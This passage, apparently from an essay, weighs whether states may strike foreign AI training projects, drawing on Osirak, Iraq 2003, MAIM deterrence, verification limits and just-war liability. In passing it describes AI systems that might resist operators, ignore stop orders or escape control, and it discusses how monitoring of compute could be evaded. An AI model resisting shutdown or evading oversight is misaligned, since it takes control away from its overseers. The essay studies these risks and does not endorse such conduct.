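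The results of the attacks are only part of the moral question. Even if the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by fifteen years, as the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated, Israel would still have been the judge in its own case. It had nuclear facilities that it did not open to inspection, as Saddam pointed out to Jafar after the raid. And if the raid backfired, Begin's fear of Saddam in 1981 could still have been reasonable.

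### Where AI differs

Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the NPT, so an attacker could ask whether they had broken a promise. Syria almost certainly had, and the IAEA had twice found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iraq had satisfied the IAEA's inspectors, which helps explain why the Security Council condemned Israel's strike unanimously. State B has made no promise to limit its AI projects, and no treaty restricts the capability of the AI systems a company may train. A's legal complaint against B would therefore be weaker than Israel's was against Iraq.

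There is also no international inspectorate for AI. When Israel and the IAEA disagreed about Osirak, other governments could compare their claims. In a dispute between A and B, other governments would have only A's intelligence and the assurances of B's company. An attack on B could also stop an inspectorate from forming, because B would have little reason to admit foreign experts to its data centres if it suspected that their reports would help A choose targets.

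Nuclear inspectors rely on being able to track nuclear material. Iran had few civilian uses for uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA could weigh it. Inspectors could count AI chips, but the count wouldn't show what the chips were for, because the same chips can train a dangerous system, run a chatbot or forecast the weather. Training also involves nothing like the 1,200 rod movements that French technicians at Osirak would have noticed. Export controls on chips somewhat resemble France's control over reactor fuel, but a reactor needs fresh fuel, whereas chips that B has already bought keep working for years.

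Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, but Iraqi scientists kept their knowledge, and the programme grew afterwards. An attack on an AI project may not even destroy the product, because a trained system is a file that engineers can copy to another site, and they normally save copies of unfinished systems too. Bombing the building would destroy chips and delay the next training run, but it might not remove a system that was already dangerous. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that advanced states rebuild faster than beginners and have more reason to continue. The countries that lead in AI are much more like Iran than Syria in this respect.

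Retaliation is also easier against data centres than it was against reactors. Iraq and Syria had no practical way to destroy Israel's reactors, but data centres in many countries are unprotected. After Iran hit several in the Gulf in March 2026, it published a list of other technology companies' sites as targets, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). A country whose data centre was bombed could bomb others in return, including those of companies uninvolved in the attack.

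An attack could also change what B's government wants. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq had scientists and a reactor before 1981 but no organized weapons programme, and the raid gave Saddam a reason to start one. If Stokes is right that China's AI work is not yet aimed at AGI, an American strike on a Chinese company could similarly lead Beijing to take over a commercial project, hide it and give it a military purpose.

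## How strong must the evidence be, and could states obtain it?

Israel and the CIA agreed in 1981 that Iraq had a reactor at Osirak, but Israel's estimate of the plutonium it could produce was eight times the CIA's. Governments could disagree far more about an AI project in state B, because the dangerous system would not exist yet. If state A wanted to use force to prevent a catastrophe, it would have to support four claims:

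- The project exists. A particular organization is training a frontier system, or is about to, at a site that A can identify.
- The project will reach a dangerous capability. The finished system could, for example, resist its operators or break into other countries' computers.
- The danger will materialize. The system would actually escape control, or its owners would actually use it to dominate others.
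- No safeguard will stop it. The developers' precautions, B's own government and milder pressure from abroad will all fail.

All four claims have to be true, so small doubts accumulate. If A is 90% sure of each, assuming that the ones before it hold, it is only 66% sure of the whole case. At 80% for each, the figure falls to 41%.

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false. International law has no agreed standard for claims of self-defence, and no single standard would suit all four claims. A should be nearly certain about the site, since an error there means bombing the wrong building. Nobody can be nearly certain how a new technology will behave, so it is fairer to require that experts with no stake in A's lead reach the same forecast from the same evidence. A needs little evidence to request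 an inspection, but a great deal to launch a missile because it cannot take a missile back. Whether the size of a feared disaster can make up for its low probability depends partly on how much harm the strike would do.

### What outsiders can observe

A large training run is hard to hide completely. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that a run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the system is finished. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest sites give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Electricity use shows roughly how hard a site is working, and sales records show how many chips B has bought openly.

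None of this shows what the chips are doing. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to scrap its SS-20 missiles but let it keep its SS-25s. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the two had an identical first stage. Inspectors could still tell them apart with radiation detectors, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. But two training runs on the same chips may have no physical difference for a detector to find.

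A state could mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. A state could also miss a real bid for dominance, because a developer can split a training run between several sites or countries. Governments have watched nuclear forces from space for decades, yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* accepts that satellites alone would leave some uncertainty about them.

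A project's capability is harder to judge than its existence. Outsiders often estimate capability from the amount of computation a training run uses, but better algorithms can achieve the same result with less. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had cost far less than its American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without further training when they use more computation to answer a question. A limit on training would miss those gains.

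Spies and insiders can supply evidence that satellites cannot, such as test results, internal plans and accident records. Delaney thinks American companies' security is too weak to stop China from following their technical progress. But stolen forecasts can still be wrong. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers have failed to predict how good their next model will be at tasks like finding software flaws, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training. Delaney also points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on it. An insider might know that a system had ignored an order to stop, but not whether its successor would do the same on a scale that mattered.

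### Where the line would be

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a March 2025 RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticizes MAIM on the grounds that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This is partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. The three researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. Mazarr repeats the argument about intelligence in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single step would give one country control over the others.

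In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call the same difficulty salami slicing, meaning that a developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A defender of MAIM who replied to their essay conceded that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce the danger. They name fully automated AI research as a line, but argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that courts are able to apply vague words like "reasonable".

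This is a good reply about deterrence, since a government can frighten a rival by being unpredictable, but it is much less convincing as a defence of an actual strike. The word "reasonable" works in court because a judge with no stake in the case applies it. A would have to tell other governments what B had done, and they could not check a complaint that B had come too near a line A had deliberately left vague.

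MIRI objects that drawing the line at automated research would leave almost no margin for error because it comes so late. It also finds the plan circular, because A would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but is supposed to use that threat to obtain the inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. But crossing an early line proves very little unless B has agreed to it. Many harmless companies build large data centres, while few would let thousands of AIs redesign themselves unsupervised. The signs that are easiest to see are therefore the weakest evidence of danger, and the strongest evidence may come when A has little time left.

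### Whether the danger would materialize

Satellites and spies could not establish whether a capable system would cause a catastrophe, because B's own scientists may not know. Experts disagree widely, and most are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

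More recent work still shows experts divided. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and about thirty governments backed, said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. In a survey of 111 AI experts published the same year, Severin Field found one camp that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such arguments.

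A could use Field's last finding to argue that the sceptics have not read enough. That may be true of some, but it does not show that the worried camp's estimates are right. With opinion this divided, A could find a respectable scientist to support almost any estimate, so one scientist's estimate should not carry much weight.

The surveys also asked about AI in general, not about a particular project. If the overall chance of catastrophe were 5%, spread evenly over fifty large training runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.1%. B's project might be far riskier than this average, but A would need evidence about that project to show it. General alarm about AI is a reason to ask every developer for better precautions.

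### Proving a negative

A would also have to show that no safeguard would work, and it is hard to prove that something is absent. Daley illustrates this with the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so negotiators discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

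Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban could always imagine a test that the instruments would miss. For example, a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it would have needed suitable rock and a great deal of digging, which might have given the test away. Opponents assumed that a cheating state would overcome these difficulties, while supporters stressed them.

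Daley expects the same dispute over AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, inspectors would want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computers and which sites do secret work. The inspected country would withhold some of it, and the other side, left with more doubt, would demand more access. Better analysis could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

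Engineers are trying to build tools that prove compliance without revealing secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that checks a declared workload by recomputing it, and a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools. Daley considers it conjecture that these tools would work against a determined state. He aims to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, which is a more modest goal than proof.

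If A attacked because B could not prove its project safe, A would be demanding a proof that no developer could give, since critics can always imagine another way for a system to fail. Evidence from insiders that a safeguard had failed, however, would give B a specific claim to answer.

### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, probably had chemical weapons and possessed mobile factories for biological ones. After the invasion, searchers found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile factories and no substantial chemical stocks. *Case Study* (2005), by the WMD Commission that President Bush appointed to explain the error, blames poor collection and careless handling of evidence. The commissioners found no sign that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments.

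The agencies' suspicion was reasonable at first. In November 1990 they had predicted that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. They did not want to underestimate Iraq again, and over the following decade their suspicion became a presumption, until analysts were in effect asking for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

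When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that it wanted them for centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, but analysts treated this as a cover story, and by then almost nothing Iraq could say or show would have counted in its favour.

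The claim about mobile factories came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence was handling him. The estimate that Iraq "has" biological weapons rested almost entirely on his account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated Curveball's story at the United Nations, including an accident that had supposedly killed twelve people. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but nobody told Powell. The president's daily briefings also made thin evidence look stronger, because several reports from the same source could seem to confirm each other.

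The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* recounts that UN inspectors, who had wide access to Iraqi sites before the invasion, were not finding the weapons. Defenders of the agencies point out that other countries' intelligence services also thought Iraq had them. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), the chair of Britain's official inquiry into the war said that most of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue. He found that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that nobody had challenged the assessments behind it. By July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis.

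Like Iraq's aluminium tubes, AI chips have several uses, and a suspicious analyst will think of the worst one. A government surprised by DeepSeek might assume next time that its rival was hiding something bigger. It could then dismiss a good safety test as a cover story and treat a denial as concealment. Before relying on its assessment, A should be able to say what finding in B would change its mind. If B offered to let inspectors in, A would have a strong reason to wait for their report.

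### The unilateralist's curse

If each government could strike on its own judgment, there would be too many strikes, even if all of them weighed the evidence honestly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that when several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, the one who takes it is usually the one with the highest estimate of its value, and that estimate is probably too high. One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war came, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

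Suppose that *N* states would each strike a project they judged catastrophic, and that each has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmless project that way. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five states and a 5% chance each, at least one would strike a harmless project about 23% of the time. If at least three of the five had to agree before any strike, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

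This caution also makes states more likely to fail to act on real dangers. Suppose each of the five states independently recognizes a real danger 60% of the time. At least one will recognize it 99% of the time, but at least three will do so only 68% of the time. Under the stricter rule, the states would fail to act on nearly a third of real dangers.

Whether it is better to let any state strike alone or to require three to agree depends partly on how common dangerous projects are. If one project in a hundred would cause a catastrophe and any state may strike alone, about 96% of the projects attacked will be harmless. If three states must agree, the figure falls to about 14%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would kill everyone might still prefer to let states strike alone, but only if the strikes reliably work and do not start wars that are nearly as bad.

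All these figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same defector, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful strike is 5% under either rule. Even a partial overlap greatly raises the risk. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance that one false report misleads all five, and that otherwise each has a 2.6% chance of erring independently, which keeps every state's total error rate at about 5%. The chance that at least three agree to attack a harmless project is then about 2.5%, some twenty times higher than if all their errors were independent. Even if they still recognized real dangers as often, nearly four out of five of the strikes they agreed on would hit harmless projects.

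Allies that receive A's intelligence would therefore give it more votes without adding much evidence. The same would have been true if several governments had voted on Curveball's story. Sharing can still help if A hands over the raw material, because others may find the flaw in it. It does harm when A passes on conclusions that nobody else can check, which is a reason for any international body to gather some evidence of its own.

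A state that has to decide alone can correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, an agent that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. When four agents could act, each should wait until its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero, where a standard deviation is the typical size of its errors. In practice, if only one capable state wants to strike, it should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it is mistaken.

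*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support this advice. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against doing so. They suggest people may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Even if the objection is correct about leaks and inventions, it applies poorly to air strikes, which kill people and invite retaliation.

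The same reasoning counts against vetoes, since one overcautious member can block a justified action just as one overconfident state can launch an unjustified one. It also applies to B's company. If five developers could each start a dangerous training run, the one most confident that it was safe would be the most likely to go ahead, and would probably be overconfident. A can fairly tell B that one company should not decide alone whether to train, provided A accepts the same rule for its own companies.

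## Would a strike do more good than harm?

Even if most governments came to agree with state A that state B's training run was dangerous, state A would still have to show that an attack is likely to work, that no peaceful measure has a reasonable chance of working, and that the harm would not be excessive. These criteria (prospect of success, last resort and proportionality) depend on one another. An attack that achieves little cannot justify much harm, and a good alternative can make even an effective attack unnecessary.

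### What an attack would leave intact

Missiles can destroy chips, buildings and power equipment, but not the engineers' knowledge or copies of the system stored elsewhere. B may have other data centres, and its companies may be able to rent computing power abroad. A can therefore hope only to delay the project. Companies have built the largest data centres in under two years, so one strike might set B's company back by about that long, or much less if it has spare capacity.

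Other developers would keep working in the meantime. Some publish their models' weights, the numbers a system learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. If the best of these models are only months behind the leading project, A could destroy that project and systems almost as capable would remain on computers in many countries. The gap may be larger than it looks, because companies may have stronger unreleased systems.

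To hold everyone back for longer, A would have to attack many more sites. Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that a state could prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence first, which gives a threatened state a reason to hurry.

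A defender of MAIM can answer that interrupting one training run doesn't require hitting hundreds of targets, and that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected sabotage and cyberattack to make air strikes unnecessary. This is a fair answer if A only wants to stop a particular run, but a much weaker one if A wants to keep B from ever building a dangerous system, because B would adapt. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no one could expect a first strike to succeed, and B could do the same after the first attack. A would then have to keep attacking, with less effect each time.

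### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose B's project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 80 million lives. Suppose also that a strike would cut that risk to 0.9%, saving 8 million lives in expectation, but would have a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, an expected loss of 25 million. On these numbers, the strike would be expected to kill about three times as many people as it saved.

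A few ordinary doubts are enough to make the reduction in risk small. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attack stops the run, a 40% chance that no other developer builds a similar system in the meantime, and a 50% chance that somebody uses the delay to make such systems safe. If all three have to happen, the strike removes only 10% of the risk.

Changing any one of the main numbers can make the two sides equal:

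| What changes | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths in war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 million | 25 million |
| The risk of war falls to 1.6% | 8 million | 8 million |
| The risk of catastrophe rises to about 3.1% | 25 million | 25 million |
| The strike removes about 31% of the catastrophe risk | 25 million | 25 million |

If the risk of war is below 1.6%, or the risk of catastrophe is above about 3.1%, the strike is expected to save more lives than it takes. Nobody can measure either risk that precisely, so honest officials using the same method could reach opposite conclusions. If A attributed all of the AI Impacts survey's 5% median risk to B's project, the strike would save 40 million expected lives and seem justified. If A spread that risk evenly over fifty training runs, the strike would save only 0.8 million expected lives.

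The illustration also assumes that the strike makes a catastrophe less likely. If B's government responded by taking over the project, hiding it and cutting back on safety testing, the risk might rise from 1% to 1.1%. The expected death toll would then be 8 million higher even if no war followed. And for people who think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, the strike would have to be expected to save more lives than it took.

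### How a limited strike could become a war

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might take the risk. It may expect a limited attack to stay limited, because neither side wants a nuclear war. They also note that being able to use conventional weapons or a cyberattack might make a strike more likely, since the attacker could expect a milder response. But B's leaders could reason the same way when choosing how to retaliate, and each side could keep taking steps it considered limited.

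Fear of superintelligence could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that a nuclear state that expects AI to disarm it might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically. Either measure would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. The two risks in the illustration are therefore linked, because a firmer belief among governments that superintelligence is near makes a strike both more tempting and more likely to end in nuclear war.

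If A fears domination by B, Goldstein and Salib also give it a reason to doubt how much it would gain from a strike. Nuclear weapons are fairly simple and are not networked, and some countries keep them on submarines that are hard to find. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, but they think AI might therefore be unable to neutralize these weapons. If deterrence survived, a nuclear-armed A that lost the race would lose influence abroad but could still protect its own territory. It would be hard to call a nuclear war proportionate to that loss.

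Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. On that view, A would be trading one catastrophic risk for another. Rodin, in a passage quoted by Banta, argues that wars tend to escalate, which can make even careful, good-faith estimates of the harm "wildly inaccurate". If Rodin is right, A should assume that its estimate of the harm is probably too low.

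### After the fighting

Banta's own objection is that Buchanan, Keohane and Doyle say too little about what happens after a preventive war. To test their proposals, Banta imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq as they would have wanted it. In this version, Iraq really has the weapons and the links to terrorists, much of the world accepts the American-led coalition as legitimate, and the United States has agreed to an impartial review.

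Banta concludes that the occupation would probably have gone just as badly. Research on occupations suggests that stability takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or more than 500,000 for Iraq, and the United States never had even 200,000 there. Banta expects that it would still have sent a small force, because announcing a force of half a million would have made Iraqis suspect a war of conquest, and that looting and insurgency would have followed. Banta cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths in the real war, most of them due to its aftermath. Waiting would probably have been less harmful, in Banta's view, even if terrorists had eventually used Iraqi weapons against the United States and it had then fought a defensive war.

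Buchanan's answer about incentives applies here too, since a government that expects a penalty for disproportionate harm has a reason to plan more carefully. Banta replies that once the reviewers confirmed the threat, the victor would largely keep control of the occupation and would still be tempted to play down the resistance it was likely to face. Buchanan and Keohane's contract could partly fix this by requiring a plan for the aftermath and a second review some years later. But no contract could have supplied the missing soldiers or persuaded Iraqis to accept foreign rule.

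A strike on a data centre involves no occupation, so much of Banta's case does not apply to it directly, but it would if A wanted to be sure that B did not rebuild. A would then need inspectors in B, and if B refused to admit them, A might begin to seek a change of government, as the attackers did in Iran in 2026. Nobody could occupy a nuclear-armed great power to achieve that. Banta also cites Luban's point that people under attack cannot know that the attacker will stop once it has removed the threat, so B's citizens would have good reason to support rebuilding, even if many of them had disliked the project.

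Banta's preference for waiting is harder to defend when the danger is extinction, because there would be nobody left to fight a defensive war. Banta accepts McMahan's view that a preventive war could be proportionate against a threat "near-apocalyptic in magnitude", if the threat, discounted for uncertainty, still substantially outweighed the certain harms of the war. Banta would treat such a war as a temporary exception to the rule against preventive war, an idea from the political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain.

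### Counting future generations

If A also counts people who have not been born, the exception becomes almost unlimited, because almost any chance of extinction could justify almost any war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, as in the illustration, would then save 10 trillion expected lives, far more than the 25 million expected deaths in war. Cutting it by one in twenty million would outweigh a war that was certain to kill 500 million people.

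One way to limit this argument is to apply it to the war as well. If a nuclear war had a 2% chance of permanently ending civilization, a strike with a 5% chance of starting one would carry a 0.1% risk of losing the same future, which would cancel the gain in the illustration. This stops A from counting future people only in favor of a strike, but the decision then depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

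On philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of proportionality, which Banta adopts, a state must count every kind of harm its war would cause, but only the benefits connected to its just cause. If A's just cause is to protect people's rights, A may count the 8 billion people whom an AI could kill. A would find it harder to justify counting people who would never exist, because nobody violates their rights. Some philosophers, such as Jan Narveson, hold more generally that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people.

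Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton defends a version of this view, but any cutoff looks arbitrary, and a government could get around it by rounding its estimate up. Hurka's limit is better for judging a war because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. It also leaves A with a strong reason to act, since 8 billion deaths would be an enormous harm even if future people didn't count. Counting future generations would multiply the value of peaceful ways to reduce the risk by as much as it multiplies the value of a strike.

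### What A could try first

Suppose negotiation has a 25% chance of producing a deal that halves the 1% risk. Negotiating would then save 10 million lives in expectation, compared with 8 million for the strike, and would not add to the risk of war. A would have to compare the strike with this option rather than with doing nothing.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). By September the two governments had opened a dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They will also speed up work on military crisis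 communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). That week, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). None of these agreements limits a training run, but the incident channel would let A show B its evidence and ask for a halt. If A had not used it, A could hardly call a strike its last resort.

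Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a deal because they think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. They propose verifying that neither side is building superintelligence, which they think is easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This seems too hopeful, since the same chips can be used for both. Some contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

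Some options would require less trust. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that promises alone would not be enough. Mazarr would also invest in intelligence, keeping up with rivals, and above all resilience, such as better protection for power grids and other critical infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures would help most if A fears that B will use AI to dominate it, and less against an AI that escaped everyone's control. If B hardened its data centres too, A might feel pressure to strike before the work was finished.

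Slowing down would address loss of control more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

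A strike might also gain a year or two, but a company whose data centre had just been bombed would be more likely to spend that time rebuilding in secret than improving its safety research. The weakness of Amodei's plan is that B might see it as a way to preserve A's lead, because Amodei rejects a general pause, wants to keep export controls on China, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

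A could object that there is no time for any of this. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The last-resort condition does not require A to wait until it is too late, so A may set a deadline, but it should first try measures that work quickly. It could offer to suspend its own largest training run for 90 days if B did the same, and both governments could examine the evidence during the pause.

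## Can AI developers who have done nothing culpable be liable to defensive harm?

Suppose B refuses to pause, and the only way A can still stop the training run would kill some of the people working on it. In a calculation of expected lives, their deaths count the same as any others. Most people would weigh them differently if the people killed had lost their right not to be harmed, as a gunman does when he fires into a crowd. Philosophers call this loss liability to defensive harm. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes it from desert. If a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody is in danger. If he is only liable, there is no such reason, but killing him to protect someone would not wrong him.

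Even if A had a just cause against B as a state, it would still have to justify killing the individuals in the building. Consider five people in B. A chief executive approved the run. A safety researcher tests the system and believes her work makes it less dangerous. A junior engineer maintains some of the training software. An electrician keeps the power on at the data centre. A citizen with no connection to the company pays taxes, some of which subsidize its chips. Suppose the run would end in loss of control and kill millions of people, but none of the five knows this, and all have behaved reasonably given what they know.

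### From posing a threat to being at fault

Judith Jarvis Thomson sets the lowest bar for liability to defensive harm. In McMahan's version of one of her examples, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above you. The man will crush you to death and survive unless you impale him on your umbrella. Thomson thinks you may kill him, although he has done nothing, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. On this causal account, AI developers' good faith makes no difference to whether they are liable. But the account is hard to apply to an AI company, because the AI system would do the killing and thousands of people would have helped to build it. The executive who gives the order comes closest to posing the threat herself.

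Michael Otsuka replies that the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, so killing him is no more permissible than killing a bystander. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Otsuka holds people responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that those actions are dangerous. The five people in B acted by choice, so whether they meet these conditions depends on what they were aware of. An executive who has read the company's risk assessments may meet them, but an electrician who thinks the building runs chatbots does not.

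McMahan agrees that the falling man is not liable, but he holds people liable for risks they only dimly recognize. In his example, a conscientious driver's well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is blameless, but he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk to others. McMahan thinks it fairer for the driver to die than the pedestrian. A man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable on his view, because making a call is not a risky kind of activity and the man could not have foreseen the danger.

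Training a frontier system is more like driving than like making a phone call, because many AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe in it. An executive can therefore hardly claim that nobody thought the work risky, and a junior engineer probably cannot either. An electrician could more plausibly say that about their own work, since wiring buildings does not usually endanger foreigners.

McMahan thinks a person can be liable even if someone else carries out the harm. He imagines an official whose dishonest legal arguments made it possible to torture suspects, and thinks an innocent suspect could permissibly harm the official if that would prevent her torture. But a murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child, because her choice did not cause the murder in the right way, though McMahan does not say what the right way is. The executive resembles the official, while the taxpayer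 seems closer to the mother.

Jonathan Quong thinks McMahan is wrong to hold the driver liable. He argues that careful driving benefits society so much that pedestrians have no right that others refrain from it, so the driver does not treat anyone as if they lacked a right. Quong contrasts the driver with a frightened woman who mistakes an innocent visitor for his murderous twin and is about to shoot the visitor. Her belief is reasonable, but shooting him would be permissible only if he had lost his right to life, and he has not. On Quong's moral status account, she is therefore liable and the driver is not.

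B's executive would share the driver's protection only if she could show that frontier training is also a justified practice. Driving has traffic laws, insurance and long accident records, and most pedestrians also use cars or buses. People in A have had no say over B's training run and may gain little from it. If they have a right not to be exposed to its risks, the executive is more like the woman with the gun, because the executive is acting as if they had no such right.

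Ferzan's *Culpable Aggression* (2012) requires fault for liability. An aggressor is liable if he intends to kill purposely, knowingly or recklessly, without justification or excuse, so none of the five people would be liable. Critics find this too strict, because it implies that the careful driver is not liable either, and most people think the pedestrian may save herself. But Ferzan holds that defensive acts can be permissible for reasons other than liability, so the pedestrian might still be justified. Some philosophers, including Quong, suggest that people may give their own lives extra weight. A's citizens could appeal to that idea, but so could the people in B's data centre if A attacked it with missiles.

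### Small parts in a large project

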